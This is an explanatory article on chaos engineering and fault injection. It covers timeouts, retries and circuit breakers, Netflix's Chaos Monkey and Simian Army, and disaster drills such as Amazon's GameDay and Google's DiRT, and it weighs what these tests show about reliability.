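# Chaos engineering and fault injection as tests of how automated systems fail

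## Partial failure, automatic recovery and the idea of injecting faults

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running computer system to find out whether its automatic recovery works. Netflix made the idea widely known from 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. Chaos engineering builds on fault injection, an older and broader technique in which engineers cause a chosen fault and observe the response. Chaos engineers prefer to do this in production, the live system that serves real users, because a test copy rarely has the same size or traffic. Researchers have since begun to inject faults around AI agents.

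*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the standard vocabulary. A fault is an underlying problem, such as a crashed server, a bug or a wrong setting, and it can lie dormant for years. Once active, it produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches users, so that the service no longer does what it should, the result is a failure. Many errors never reach users, and most recovery mechanisms exist to stop them before they do.

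### One slow service

Suppose an online shop builds each product page from four services, which supply the description and price, the stock level, the customer reviews and a row of recommendations. A web server takes the visitor's request, calls all four services and assembles the page. It can work on 200 pages at once. On a normal day, 100 requests arrive every second and each takes a tenth of a second, so about ten pages are in progress at any moment.

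Now the recommendation service slows down and takes five seconds to answer. Every page then takes five seconds too, which would put 500 pages in progress at once. After about two seconds, pages waiting for recommendations fill all 200 places, and new visitors get nothing, although prices, stock and reviews still work. This began as a partial failure, in which some parts of a system fail or slow down while the rest keep running, and the waiting alone turned it into a total failure. Amazon's article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that, in general, a caller that waits longer also holds memory, threads and connections for longer, until one of them runs out.

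A timeout limits the wait. If the web server stops waiting for recommendations after 0.3 seconds, a page takes at most 0.4 seconds, about 40 pages are in progress at once, and the shop keeps working with a gap where the recommendations would be. The limit is hard to choose. Amazon's engineers decide what rate of false alarms they can accept, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout so that 99.9% of normal calls finish within it. A much longer limit gives little protection, and a much shorter one can turn a small slowdown into a flood of abandoned and repeated calls.

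A retry sends the call again, which works well when a fault is brief or affects only some requests, but it adds load. In an example from Amazon, a request passes through five layers of services, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts failing, it receives 3⁵, or 243, times its usual load, and the overload can continue after the original fault is gone. Amazon's engineers therefore prefer to retry at only one layer, to lengthen the pause between attempts (backoff) and to randomise it so that callers do not all retry at once (jitter). A customer may also be charged twice if the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost. Services can prevent this by making requests idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no effect beyond that of the first.

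A fallback serves something simpler, such as a fixed list of bestsellers. Failover moves the work from a failed part to a healthy one, such as a second copy of the recommendation service in another data centre. A circuit breaker temporarily stops the calls. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) credits the engineer Michael Nygard with popularising the technique and describes three states. While the breaker is closed, calls pass through and it counts failures. When the failures reach a threshold, which is five timeouts in a row in Fowler's example, the breaker opens and every further call immediately returns an error without contacting the service. After an interval, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a single trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if it times out, the wait restarts. While the breaker is open, the shop doesn't spend 0.3 seconds per page on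 a call that will probably fail, and the slow service gets no traffic as it recovers.

### Code that runs only when something breaks

When an online shop is working normally, visitors use the normal path thousands of times an hour and never trigger the fallback. A bug in the fallback may therefore go unnoticed for years, while one in the normal path shows up on the first day. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* points out that by the time the fallback bug matters, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it works.

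The article's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's shop had begun to show shipping speeds beside every product. The data came from a supply-chain database that could not handle the website's traffic, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers, with a fallback to query the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The web servers hung waiting for it, so no pages loaded. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have removed the shipping speeds from the product pages.

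A test that broke one cache would have passed, because the problem occurred only when many caches were down together. Amazon's engineers concluded that they should mostly avoid fallbacks. They either put the effort into the main path or run the backup path alongside it all the time, so that the backup code is used regularly. Running both paths is an alternative to testing recovery by fault injection, but it requires more capacity, and not every service can have a second path of equal quality.

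In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues tried to measure how common such bugs are beyond a single company. They drew 198 failures at random from the public bug trackers of five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They kept only serious reports from 2010 or later, and left out those reported by the person assigned to fix them, since this suggested that the failure had occurred in testing rather than real use. Two inspectors examined each case separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them by hand.

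Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of these the software had detected an error that was not fatal in itself, had signalled it, and had then handled it wrongly. Among the other 150 failures the share was 25%. Many of the mistakes were crude:

- In 35% of the catastrophic cases the error-handling code was empty or only wrote a line to a log, or it shut down the whole cluster in response to far too broad a class of errors, or it still contained a programmer's note such as "TODO". One such note took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
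- In another 23% the code was so wrong that any test which ran it once would have exposed the bug.
- The remaining 34% were complicated cases that the developers had not foreseen.

The numbers need some care, partly because HBase alone supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophes. The team studied bug trackers, which record software bugs, but not the discussion forums where users tend to report wrong settings. Errors that the software handled correctly produced no reports, so the 92% applies only to catastrophes, and the team did not count how often error handling works.

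The study only partly supports chaos engineering. It supports testing recovery code, since that is where the catastrophic failures came from. But Hadoop's developers already had a tool for injecting errors, and it presumably missed the failures in the sample, many of which needed a rare sequence of events before an error could do damage. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it. They also found that three machines or fewer were enough to trigger 98% of the failures, and that a unit test, a small automated check on one piece of code, could reproduce 77%. Given those results, the reason for experimenting on live users is not obvious. The best one is probably that the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they worked out how to reproduce it, and that each system they studied was a single product. The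 shop's page depends on several services, perhaps run by different teams, so there is no one program in which to write the test.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. In *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) injected errors into 339 error-handling blocks in three large Java applications under a realistic workload. Only 18 blocks kept the application's visible behaviour unchanged. This is a strict standard, since a block that shows the user an accurate error message does not meet it. They classed 34 blocks as the weakest, the kind that could leave developers with little information about a real failure. Meiklejohn's doctoral thesis (2024) describes how exhaustive fault injection at one of the largest food delivery services in the United States revealed previously unnoticed recovery bugs.

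### From circuit pins to live services

Fault injection began with hardware in the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched the effect. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys the methods that followed. Some teams used probes to force currents into a chip's pins. Others used electromagnetic fields or heavy-ion radiation, which flips bits at random places inside a chip. A Swedish system called FIST placed a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to radiation and detected errors by comparing it with the other. Software tools then made the work cheaper by corrupting memory and processor registers directly. Hsueh and colleagues note that because the faults are artificial, the method cannot be used to measure how often real ones will occur, which is still true today.

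*Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes Ballista, a tool that called 233 operating-system functions with mixtures of valid and invalid inputs, such as a file opened for reading where the function needed to write. A function passed a test if it neither crashed nor hung. On the ten systems tested, between 42% and 63% of the functions crashed or hung on at least one input. Ballista could not detect when a function accepted bad input without returning an error, because that would have required detailed knowledge of how each function should respond.

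Chaos engineering moved fault injection from the laboratory into production, and Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main difference between chaos engineering and earlier fault injection. Experimenters can test the system at full scale with real traffic, but the injection must not slow the service much, they have only the measurements that production monitoring provides, and a mistake can corrupt data or lose money.

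### The steps of a chaos experiment

Practitioners set out the method in a short online manifesto, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019. An experiment on the shop would run as follows.

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. The shop might use orders per minute. Netflix engineers, in *Chaos Engineering* (2017), use the number of video streams that customers start each second, and prefer such measures to internal ones because they capture what users receive.
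2. State a hypothesis: orders will hold steady even if recommendations take five seconds.
3. Inject the fault for a small group of visitors, and leave a similar control group alone.
4. Compare the two groups and try to disprove the hypothesis.
5. Stop, either at the planned end or as soon as the harm passes a preset limit.
6. Repair whatever weakness appeared, and run the experiment again.

The manifesto itself lists only the first four steps. The need to stop follows from one of its five further principles, which is to minimize the blast radius (the share of users or servers that an experiment can harm). The other four are to frame the hypothesis around the steady state, to choose faults that resemble real events, to experiment in production, and to automate the experiments so that they run continuously. One reason for the last two, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the results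 then describe the latest version of the system under its current workload.

According to the manifesto, the harder it is to disturb the steady state, the more confidence engineers can have in the system. That confidence applies only to the faults they tried and the load at the time. If an online shop keeps working when one service is slow, that doesn't show it would survive losing all its caches at once. The choice of steady state matters just as much. If it is measured by orders, the test can miss a fault that displays the wrong price, because customers will still place orders and the number might even increase.

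### Accidents, worst cases and attacks

The value of a passed test also depends on how the fault was chosen. Random faults show how a system copes with ordinary failures, and if their mix resembles that of real crashes, they give a rough idea of how often the system will fail. They seldom produce the unusual combinations behind many of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. A tester can instead look for the worst case. Ftape, a University of Illinois tool that Hsueh and colleagues describe, could inject faults into whichever components were busiest. A failure triggered this way proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how likely it is to matter.

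An attacker can also study the defences, adapt to them and send false data that looks correct. Avizienis and colleagues therefore separate malicious faults from nonmalicious ones, and a good record against crashes and overload is weak evidence that a system is safe from attack. Even so, an accidental fault can do the same damage as an attack, as in one case from the 2014 study where a faulty computer sent reports that a hostile one could also have sent. The computer, which had defective memory, was reading files from HDFS, detected corruption in almost every block of data and reported the blocks as damaged. The central server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the data as unrecoverable for everyone.

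An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls an outside program (a tool), reads the result and chooses again. Any one of these can fail while the rest keep working: the tool, the model's reply, a message from another agent, the confirmation that an action took effect, the agent's access to a file or account, or the framework that runs the loop.

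## Netflix's Chaos Monkey and Simian Army

In August 2008, a corrupted database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days. The company decided to stop relying on single large machines and began moving to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers. On AWS, it could run each service on many small servers, so that losing one would matter little. Netflix reported that it completed the move in January 2016, after seven years.

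In its own data centres Netflix rarely lost a machine, so a server could keep a customer's session, the record of what that person was doing, in its memory. On the servers it rented from AWS, the company had to expect more failures, and the sessions stored on each failed server would be lost. John Ciancutti wrote in Netflix's *5 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (2010) that he had known failures would be more common but had not thought through consequences like this one.

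Netflix built Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random during the working day, instead of simply telling its engineers not to store sessions that way. A service that can't survive the loss of a server then breaks while the engineers who wrote it are at work, rather than at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Netflix later compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway to find out whether the spare is inflated.

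Accounts of Chaos Monkey give several dates for its origin. Ciancutti's December 2010 post describes it as one of the first systems Netflix engineers built on AWS, so it was in use before the better-known post of 19 July 2011, in which Netflix introduced a "Simian Army" of similar programs. Netflix published the source code on 30 July 2012, a date inferred from a news report published the next day, *Netflix Releases Chaos Monkey Into the Wild* (Adhikari, 2012). A rewritten version 2.0 came out in October 2016 (The Register, 2016).

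### How Chaos Monkey picks a server

The original program ran once an hour, by default between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. on working days. Each run had four steps:

1. Read a registry of all running services and the groups of servers behind them.
2. Look up the settings for each service, whose owner could change the probability of a termination or opt out.
3. Draw at random, for each remaining group, whether to terminate a server.
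4. If the draw comes up, pick one server in the group at random and send AWS the command to terminate it.

Netflix keeps its servers in AWS Auto Scaling Groups, sets of identical servers that AWS holds at a chosen size. When one server disappears, AWS should start a replacement. Meanwhile, the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, should send them to the remaining servers. Terminating a server therefore tests the replacement and rerouting as well as the service's own code.

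Bennett and Tseitlin (2012), who announced the public release, explained that a probability setting of 1 means one termination per group per day, and 0.2 means one per working week on average. Stelligent's *Getting to know the Chaos Monkey*, a guide to the first version, adds that a value of 6.0 kills a server on the first run. This suggests that the program divided the daily figure among its six hourly runs, so that at 0.2 each run had a one in thirty chance of terminating a server.

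The rewritten Chaos Monkey flips a weighted coin for each group only once each weekday and, if it comes up heads, schedules a termination at a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. Owners now set μ, the average number of working days between terminations, and the chance of a termination on any one working day is p = 1/μ, according to Netflix's documentation. The probability that the next termination comes on working day n is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p.

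Suppose a group of 20 servers averages five working days between terminations, so p is 0.2. The probability of a working week without a termination is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the probability of two such weeks in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Over a year of 250 working days, the group loses about 50 servers, and each server lasts an average of 100 working days. The program terminates one server at a time regardless of group size, so a group of four loses 25% of its capacity with each termination, while a group of 400 loses 0.25%.

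By default, the rewritten Chaos Monkey leaves an average of two days, and at least one, between terminations in a group, according to Netflix's *Configuring behavior via Spinnaker*. Owners can define a group as a whole application or a cluster within it. They can also set the program to treat the same group in different regions as one. This protects databases that keep copies across regions and might not survive losing a server in each.

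In some ways the new version does less. The old one had been extended to cause other faults, such as an overloaded processor or a full disk, although most of them were off by default, according to Gremlin's *Chaos Monkey*, a guide by a company that sells fault-injection software. InfoQ's *Chaos Monkey 2.0 Runs via Spinnaker* (2016) reported that the rewrite dropped support for SSH, a way of logging in to a server remotely. These faults were presumably removed too. But the new version works through Spinnaker, Netflix's tool for releasing software, and can reach servers at Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon.

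In the year before its public release, Chaos Monkey terminated more than 65,000 servers in Netflix's production and test systems. Bennett and Tseitlin reported that most of the time nobody noticed, but the program kept turning up surprises. They didn't say how many, so the 65,000 figure shows how much Netflix tested but not how often a test found a weakness.

### The rest of the Simian Army

Three other Simian Army tools simulated failures that Chaos Monkey could not. Latency Monkey delayed a service's replies or made them fail, which is roughly what happened to the online shop's recommendations. A very long delay could make a whole service appear to be down without shutting down its servers.

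Chaos Gorilla imitated the loss of an availability zone, a group of data centres with its own power and network. It could simulate a total failure, by terminating every server in the zone, or a network partition, in which the servers kept running and could reach one another but could not communicate with anything outside the zone. A partition is in some ways the harder test, because the isolated servers keep working and callers elsewhere may wait for replies that never come. Chaos Kong, which came later, imitated the loss of a region, a geographical cluster of zones.

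The remaining monkeys did upkeep. They looked for faults that already existed and did not imitate new ones:

- Conformity Monkey shut down servers that broke house rules, for instance by not belonging to an Auto Scaling Group.
- Doctor Monkey took unhealthy servers out of service and later terminated them.
- Janitor Monkey disposed of unused resources.
- Security Monkey looked for wrong security settings and expiring certificates.
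- 10–18 Monkey checked servers that handled several languages and regions. (Its name abbreviates "localization" and "internationalization" by counting letters.)

It is unclear how much of this existed in July 2011. High Scalability's *Netflix*, a post on an engineering blog, presented all of the new monkeys as additions that Netflix had already made. Netflix was more cautious, writing that parts of the army were built "but much remains an aspiration", without specifying which parts. Chaos Monkey was certainly running. Janitor Monkey was running by the summer of 2012, when Bennett and Tseitlin described it terminating servers. Chaos Gorilla still had no automatic schedule in 2013. Netflix had not finished the software that shifts load between zones, so engineers ran Chaos Gorilla by hand, much like a game day, a scheduled exercise in which a team causes a major failure and responds to it.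 Chaos Kong does not appear in the 2011 post.

Netflix later split the Simian Army into separate programs. In the forum thread *Why did Netflix retire the Simian Army project?* (Kim, 2019), Ed Bukoski explained that this let each program develop at its own pace. Chaos Monkey is now a standalone program, Swabbie has replaced Janitor Monkey, and the conformity checks have moved into Spinnaker.

### Opting in, opting out and the trouble with Latency Monkey

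Netflix introduced new monkeys in stages. Engineers first ran a monkey in the test environment, watched how it affected the customer experience, and fixed what broke until the effect was negligible. They then moved it to production, where it affected only services whose owners had opted in. Once many had opted in, Netflix included every service by default unless its owner opted out. Chaos Monkey reached this last stage. Engineers also had to be able to stop the monkeys during a real outage, since further terminations would weaken the system even more.

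Opting in works for Chaos Monkey because the team that agrees to the test bears most of the damage. Latency Monkey also affected other teams. It delayed a service's responses, so every application that called the service slowed down, "whether they want to participate or not" (Andrus, Gopalani and Schmaus, 2014, *FIT*). For example, if the owner of a shop's recommendation service agreed to a test, the shop's product pages, search results and mobile app would all slow down, and their owners might never have heard of the test.

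The size of the damage was also unpredictable. Engineers know beforehand that Chaos Monkey will remove one server from a group, but the harm from a delay depends on the timeouts and fallbacks in every calling application, which the test was meant to check. Andrus and colleagues considered it practically impossible to foresee where failures would appear.

Hahn (2018), in *Incident Management at Netflix Velocity*, recalled that Netflix added other tools after its success with Chaos Monkey, and that a supposedly safe little experiment with one of them, Latency Monkey, "went completely off the rails". The episode led his team, which handled outages, to change how it prepared for them. Hochstein, in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, called Latency Monkey too dangerous and noted in his slides that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he arrived. He presumably wasn't counting Chaos Kong,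 because he also signed a 2015 post that describes regular Kong exercises. Andrus and colleagues built a replacement for Latency Monkey that makes selected requests fail, starting with those from a single test account.

It was still reasonable to test slow services. A tool that delays everyone can expose a missing timeout, but only by having customers run into it.

### The September 2014 reboot

In late September 2014 Amazon had to patch a security hole in Xen, the software that divides one physical machine into several rented servers. The patch required Amazon to reboot about 10% of its servers worldwide within days. These included 218 of the more than 2,700 production servers on which Netflix ran Cassandra, the database that holds much of its data.

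A replacement web server can take requests as soon as it starts, but a replacement database server, or node, must first recover its share of the data. Netflix kept three copies of everything on different Cassandra nodes, so a new node could fetch what it needed from the others. The company had begun running Chaos Monkey on Cassandra about a year earlier and had written the software to replace lost nodes. Bruce Wong, who managed chaos engineering at Netflix, told InfoQ in *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* that the biggest obstacle had been psychological.

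The hardware for 22 of the 218 nodes failed to restart. Netflix's software detected the failures and replaced all 22 nodes with little human help, and the company reported no downtime that weekend.

Netflix had not rehearsed for a failure like the reboot. Wong said the company had once taken down 33% of its machines with Chaos Gorilla, but had never lost 10% one by one over several days. In a Gorilla exercise Netflix moved traffic away from the affected zone, whereas during the reboot it kept sending traffic to the servers that Amazon was restarting. The software for replacing servers, which Netflix had practised using, therefore worked under conditions that nobody at Netflix had designed. This is better evidence that it works than another successful drill would have been.

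The reboot was still a fairly gentle test. Netflix knew which servers were on the list and had rebooted one Cassandra node beforehand to see what would happen. *How Netflix Handled the AWS Reboot*, an excerpt from the company's own account, says Netflix's staff were on "high alert". The 22 lost nodes were less than 1% of the total. Even if all 22 had failed at once, the chance that they included any given set of three nodes is about one in two million, so the danger of losing every copy of some data was small. Wong's remark that Cassandra could work with two thirds of a cluster missing holds only if the surviving third has a copy of everything, and this event was far too small to test that.

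### Evacuating a region

Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so Chaos Kong imitates the loss by redirecting all of the region's traffic to another one. According to its engineers, by the time of *Chaos Engineering* the company ran its services in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland and held such an exercise about once a month. During each exercise, they watch how many videos customers start per second across all regions. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) describes an exercise in which video starts fell in the western region and rose by a matching amount in the eastern one, while the total followed its usual daily curve. When an exercise ends, the traffic returns to its original region.

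A region that takes over another's traffic needs enough spare capacity, or must be able to add it quickly. If the two regions carried equal traffic, its load doubles. An exercise can show that there is enough capacity, that the redirection works and that customers keep watching.

A real outage began at 2.19 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday 20 September 2015. A brief network disruption hit some of the servers behind DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in the Northern Virginia region, according to Amazon's explanation as reported in *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015). More than 20 other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB then failed. Amazon had repaired DynamoDB by just after 9 a.m., but according to TechRepublic's *AWS outage*, some other services had problems until nearly 11.30.

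Netflix moved its traffic out of the region. It acknowledged a "brief availability blip" there and credited the Kong exercises with preventing anything worse, but it did not say how long the dip lasted or how many viewers it affected. The timing probably helped, because the outage began early on a Sunday morning on the east coast of the United States, when few Americans watch films.

A Kong exercise also leaves out some of the problems of a real evacuation. Engineers choose when to start the exercise, and the region they drain is working normally. During an outage, they must first recognise that the problem is regional and decide whether moving all users is less risky than waiting. Other companies may also be trying to move into the same healthy regions at the same time, which no single cloud customer can rehearse.

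### Would Netflix have coped anyway?

Netflix treated both episodes as proof that its exercises worked. The episodes show that its recovery software could handle a real event, but how much the exercises contributed is less clear. Other large sites were unavailable on and off for six to eight hours during the 2015 outage, but Netflix may have fared better because it already had two other regions running. A company with servers only in Northern Virginia could not have redirected its customers to another region, however often it had practised. A fair comparison would be with a company that had the same spare regions and had never rehearsed using them.

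The same difficulty applies to the database reboot. Cassandra keeps several copies of its data so that it can survive losing nodes, and many customers might have noticed nothing even if engineers had replaced the 22 nodes by hand. The exercises probably helped earlier, by giving Netflix a reason to write the software that replaced nodes automatically.

In 2011, readers asked why a service with so many monkeys had recently been down. Dmuino, a commenter quoted by High Scalability and apparently a Netflix engineer, answered that the latest outage came from a component in the old infrastructure, "where we have no monkeys". This gave Netflix a rough internal comparison between systems with and without monkeys, but the component also ran on different hardware and had an older design and less redundancy, any of which could explain the failure.

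Netflix's long-term availability record also does not show how much Chaos Monkey contributed. Netflix reported that its availability rose steadily during the move to AWS and approached 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. In the same years, it rewrote almost all its software and spread it over several regions. To isolate the effect of Chaos Monkey, Netflix would have had to exempt some services and compare their outages with those of similar services that were not exempt. The services that opted out would not have made a fair comparison, because teams were most likely to opt out when their servers were hard to replace.

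### What killing a server leaves untested

A server that disappears completely is one of the easier faults to handle, because other servers in its group do the same work and a caller can retry and reach a healthy one. Netflix engineers point out in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) that retrying fails if a bad software release makes every server in the group return errors. Only a fallback helps then, and Chaos Monkey can run every day for years without triggering it.

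A storm in the summer of 2012 exposed a different gap. It cut off one of Amazon's availability zones, and Netflix's load balancer failed to remove the unreachable servers from its list and kept sending them a large share of the traffic. SiliconANGLE (2012), drawing on Netflix's analysis, reported that calls to those servers hung instead of returning an immediate error, which would have let the callers try elsewhere. Chaos Monkey's tests had not revealed this problem because, when it terminates a single server, the load balancer normally works and the remaining servers are reachable. Chaos Gorilla's partition mode imitates the situation much more closely. Netflix still praised the Simian Army's performance in the storm, which may be fair for the loss of individual servers.

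The time of day also limits the test. Dmuino noted that Netflix's customers watch most in the evening and least during office hours, which is when the monkeys run. Mistakes do less harm then, but the remaining servers also have more spare capacity. A group that easily replaces a lost server at 11 a.m. might be overloaded by the same loss at 9 p.m.

In a 2011 post, High Scalability raised the broader objection that components rarely just stop, and instead become slow or intermittent, drop some work, or report that they are healthy when they are not. By the time Hochstein worked on chaos engineering at Netflix, Chaos Monkey had exposed the weaknesses that come from losing a single server. Netflix kept it running so that engineers would go on building new services to survive such a loss.

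## Company-wide disaster drills at Amazon, Google and Facebook

When Chaos Monkey shuts down a server, the other servers in its group can take over the work. Losing a whole data centre is harder to survive because the spare servers in the same building fail at the same time, the monitoring and repair tools may fail with them, and dozens of teams have to coordinate a response. Amazon, Google and Facebook each developed large drills to test how staff, procedures and machines handle such disasters. Amazon's drills began several years before Chaos Monkey.

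### GameDay at Amazon

In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, was responsible for keeping Amazon's websites available. His official title was "Master of Disaster". Fire crews can't choose when a fire will start, and they drill repeatedly because one exercise is not enough to build skill. Robbins applied the same idea at Amazon through GameDay, a programme in which the company caused major failures on purpose and its staff had to respond. Executives accepted the idea quickly. Amazon had recently suffered some large outages, and spending more on reliability clearly would not prevent every outage.

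Months before an exercise, the organisers told the whole company what size of disaster to expect, such as the destruction of a data centre, but not which data centre or which day. Teams used the time to look for single points of failure, components whose loss stops everything that depends on them. On the day, the organisers cut the power to a real facility and let its systems fail. Engineers received an alert through the normal channels and followed their usual procedures. For one exercise, Robbins invented a fire and worked out, to the minute, how a fire crew would deal with it. The organisers then posed as building staff and phoned the operations team with updates.

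The exercises revealed what Robbins called latent defects, which appear only once something else has failed. Sometimes the power cut also disabled the monitoring that should have reported it, or a management system that engineers needed for recovery. Robbins also wanted the drills to be realistic enough to expose the private servers that some administrators kept back for emergencies. His examples show which kinds of defect a drill can find, but without counts they don't show how many outages GameDay prevented.

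Because teams have months to prepare, getting through the exercise doesn't show that their services would survive a failure that came without warning. Yet the preparation may be the most useful part. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report on one of Robbins's talks, lists it first among three benefits, before the experience staff gain and the defects the exercise exposes. Robbins advised companies to start with small failures, announced in advance, and work up to whatever everybody is most afraid to turn off.

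John Allspaw, who ran smaller drills of this kind at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2011), that they build confidence but don't reproduce the mental load of a real outage that nobody understands. During a drill, somebody in the building knows the cause and can usually reverse it, whereas finding the cause of a real outage may take longer than repairing it.

### Disaster Recovery Testing at Google

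Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded a similar programme called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It began as role-playing, in which engineers talked through a catastrophe. Individual teams then tested failures of their own services. The first major outage in a DiRT exercise took down the servers that manage Google's source code and revealed several critical functions that had no copy elsewhere.

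In *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012), the programme's manager describes DiRT, which by then had become an annual event that occupied hundreds of staff and ran day and night for 72 to 96 hours. Employees knew the week or month three or four months ahead, but not the exact time. The biggest problems usually surfaced on the first day. On the second, teams in different offices ran tests on one another. By the third, people were exhausted, and the organisers wanted to see how they coped, because in a real disaster there may be nobody to take over at the end of a shift.

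A storyteller in the command centre invented the disaster, which might involve a fortune-teller or an attack by zombies. The story was partly a joke, but it also determined what was unavailable during the test. Krishnan explained in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) that the 2007 zombie scenario was more a problem of staff than of machines, because zombies attack people. Other tests had no visible disaster, and sometimes her team had somebody put corrupt data into a system to see how long it took anyone to notice.

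Two groups ran the event. A technical team designed the major tests, judged the tests that other teams had written, and caused the larger outages. A coordination team drew up the schedule and made sure that tests didn't collide. Members of both sat in the command centre, where they could see every test in progress. They worked under several rules:

- Engineers from several teams reviewed each test beforehand, and each test needed a plan for undoing it.
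- A completely new test could run first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. This was safer but less realistic, since the copy's settings often differed from those in production.
- A service could be exempt if its owners already knew that it would fail. Google counted this as a failed test. No service could be exempt on the grounds that it would certainly pass.
- If a test went wrong, the command centre reversed it or repaired the damage.

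Treynor (2020), in *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*, adds that Google uses spare capacity for the test and ends the test before it needs that capacity again. This protects users, but the drills therefore tend to avoid the hours when a failure would be hardest to absorb, as Chaos Monkey does by running during office hours.

These precautions didn't always work, and DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. *Emergency Response*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability, describes one test that went wrong. Engineers blocked access to one test database out of about a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test at once and tried to restore the permissions, but the rollback procedure was faulty because nobody had tried it in a test environment. They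 instead restored access through the database's replicas, using a method they had tested before, while developers corrected a flaw in the software that other services used to reach the database. Full recovery took an hour. The blast radius was far larger than planned because the engineers didn't understand the dependencies they were trying to find. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback before any test on this scale.

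### The simulated earthquake

The best-documented DiRT scenario was a large earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers took down a nearby data centre that housed many internal systems, which revealed that several services ran nowhere else. Some teams tried to fail over to their office workstations, but the organisers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus, since an earthquake would hit the offices as well. The loss of the data centre then broke the authentication systems in ways that few had expected, and most teams were locked out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

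The workstation failovers would probably have passed a narrower test that took down only the data centre. They failed because the organisers removed everything an earthquake would. The teams had in effect prepared for the drill rather than for a real disaster, which is a risk whenever people know roughly what is coming.

The earthquake also exposed problems with people and procedures:

- Offices elsewhere had to take over the night-time alerts, but the setting that redirected those alerts depended on a system that was down.
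- A system for approving internal requests failed over correctly. All the people who could approve anything were in Mountain View, though, and nobody else could appoint substitutes.
- In the first drill of the emergency communications plan, exactly one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the line could hold only 40. On another call, somebody put the line on hold and everyone else had to listen to the music.

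In a separate test, a data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and needed a large amount of diesel. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff on site didn't know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

Some of the technical surprises were just as hard to foresee. When engineers took down a network in São Paulo, they also lost their links in Mexico. After another test, many machines in a data centre wouldn't come back online, and it took a night and a day to discover that the system that assigns network addresses had run out. In a third test, the organisers shut down the facility that ran the company's paging system. Thousands of alerts piled up there and all went out at once when the test ended, with no way to tell the real ones from the test ones.

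### How much the DiRT results show

By 2012 each exercise produced about a thousand issues, and Krishnan's team could close 80% to 85% of them with little effort. The number of issues is a poor measure of whether Google was becoming more reliable, because 20 times as many teams were writing tests as five years earlier. Repeated tests are better evidence. Google reintroduced some faults that had led to serious failures two or three years before, and this time its engineers resolved them easily. Claburn also reported that hardly any applications still needed an exemption. But service owners decided whether to ask for one, so the decline partly reflects their confidence.

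A system can also pass a test because the test was weak. In one exercise the organisers made the network drop some of its data packets, and nobody noticed at any level of loss short of a full outage. Krishnan concluded that Google was "super-resilient" to this fault, but she also said that the team had picked a time of day with almost no traffic. The exercise therefore provides very little evidence of how Google would handle packet loss at busy times.

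Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in October 2012, was an unplanned test of Google's disaster preparations. Krishnan said that the technical systems held up well and that the problems involved people. Employees had flooded homes, no electricity or no internet connection, and some lacked the information they needed to contact others. Their questions overwhelmed the incident managers. DiRT had tested emergency procedures for years, but apparently with staff who were not dealing with a disaster at home. In the next exercise, the organisers flooded the incident managers with messages from imaginary stranded travellers, and the participants organised themselves and coped.

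### Planned outages of Chubby

Google also uses deliberate outages to address a different problem, overreliance on a service that almost never fails. Chubby is a lock service. When many computers share a task, it lets one of them take charge by holding a lock. The global version, which keeps copies in several parts of the world, failed so rarely that the owners of other services began to assume it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often visibly to users.

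Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that engineers decided to meet Chubby's existing availability target without greatly exceeding it. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If no real failure has brought availability below the target in a quarter, engineers take Chubby down on purpose. Any service that can't work without Chubby then breaks soon after its owners add the dependency, during an outage that engineers can end.

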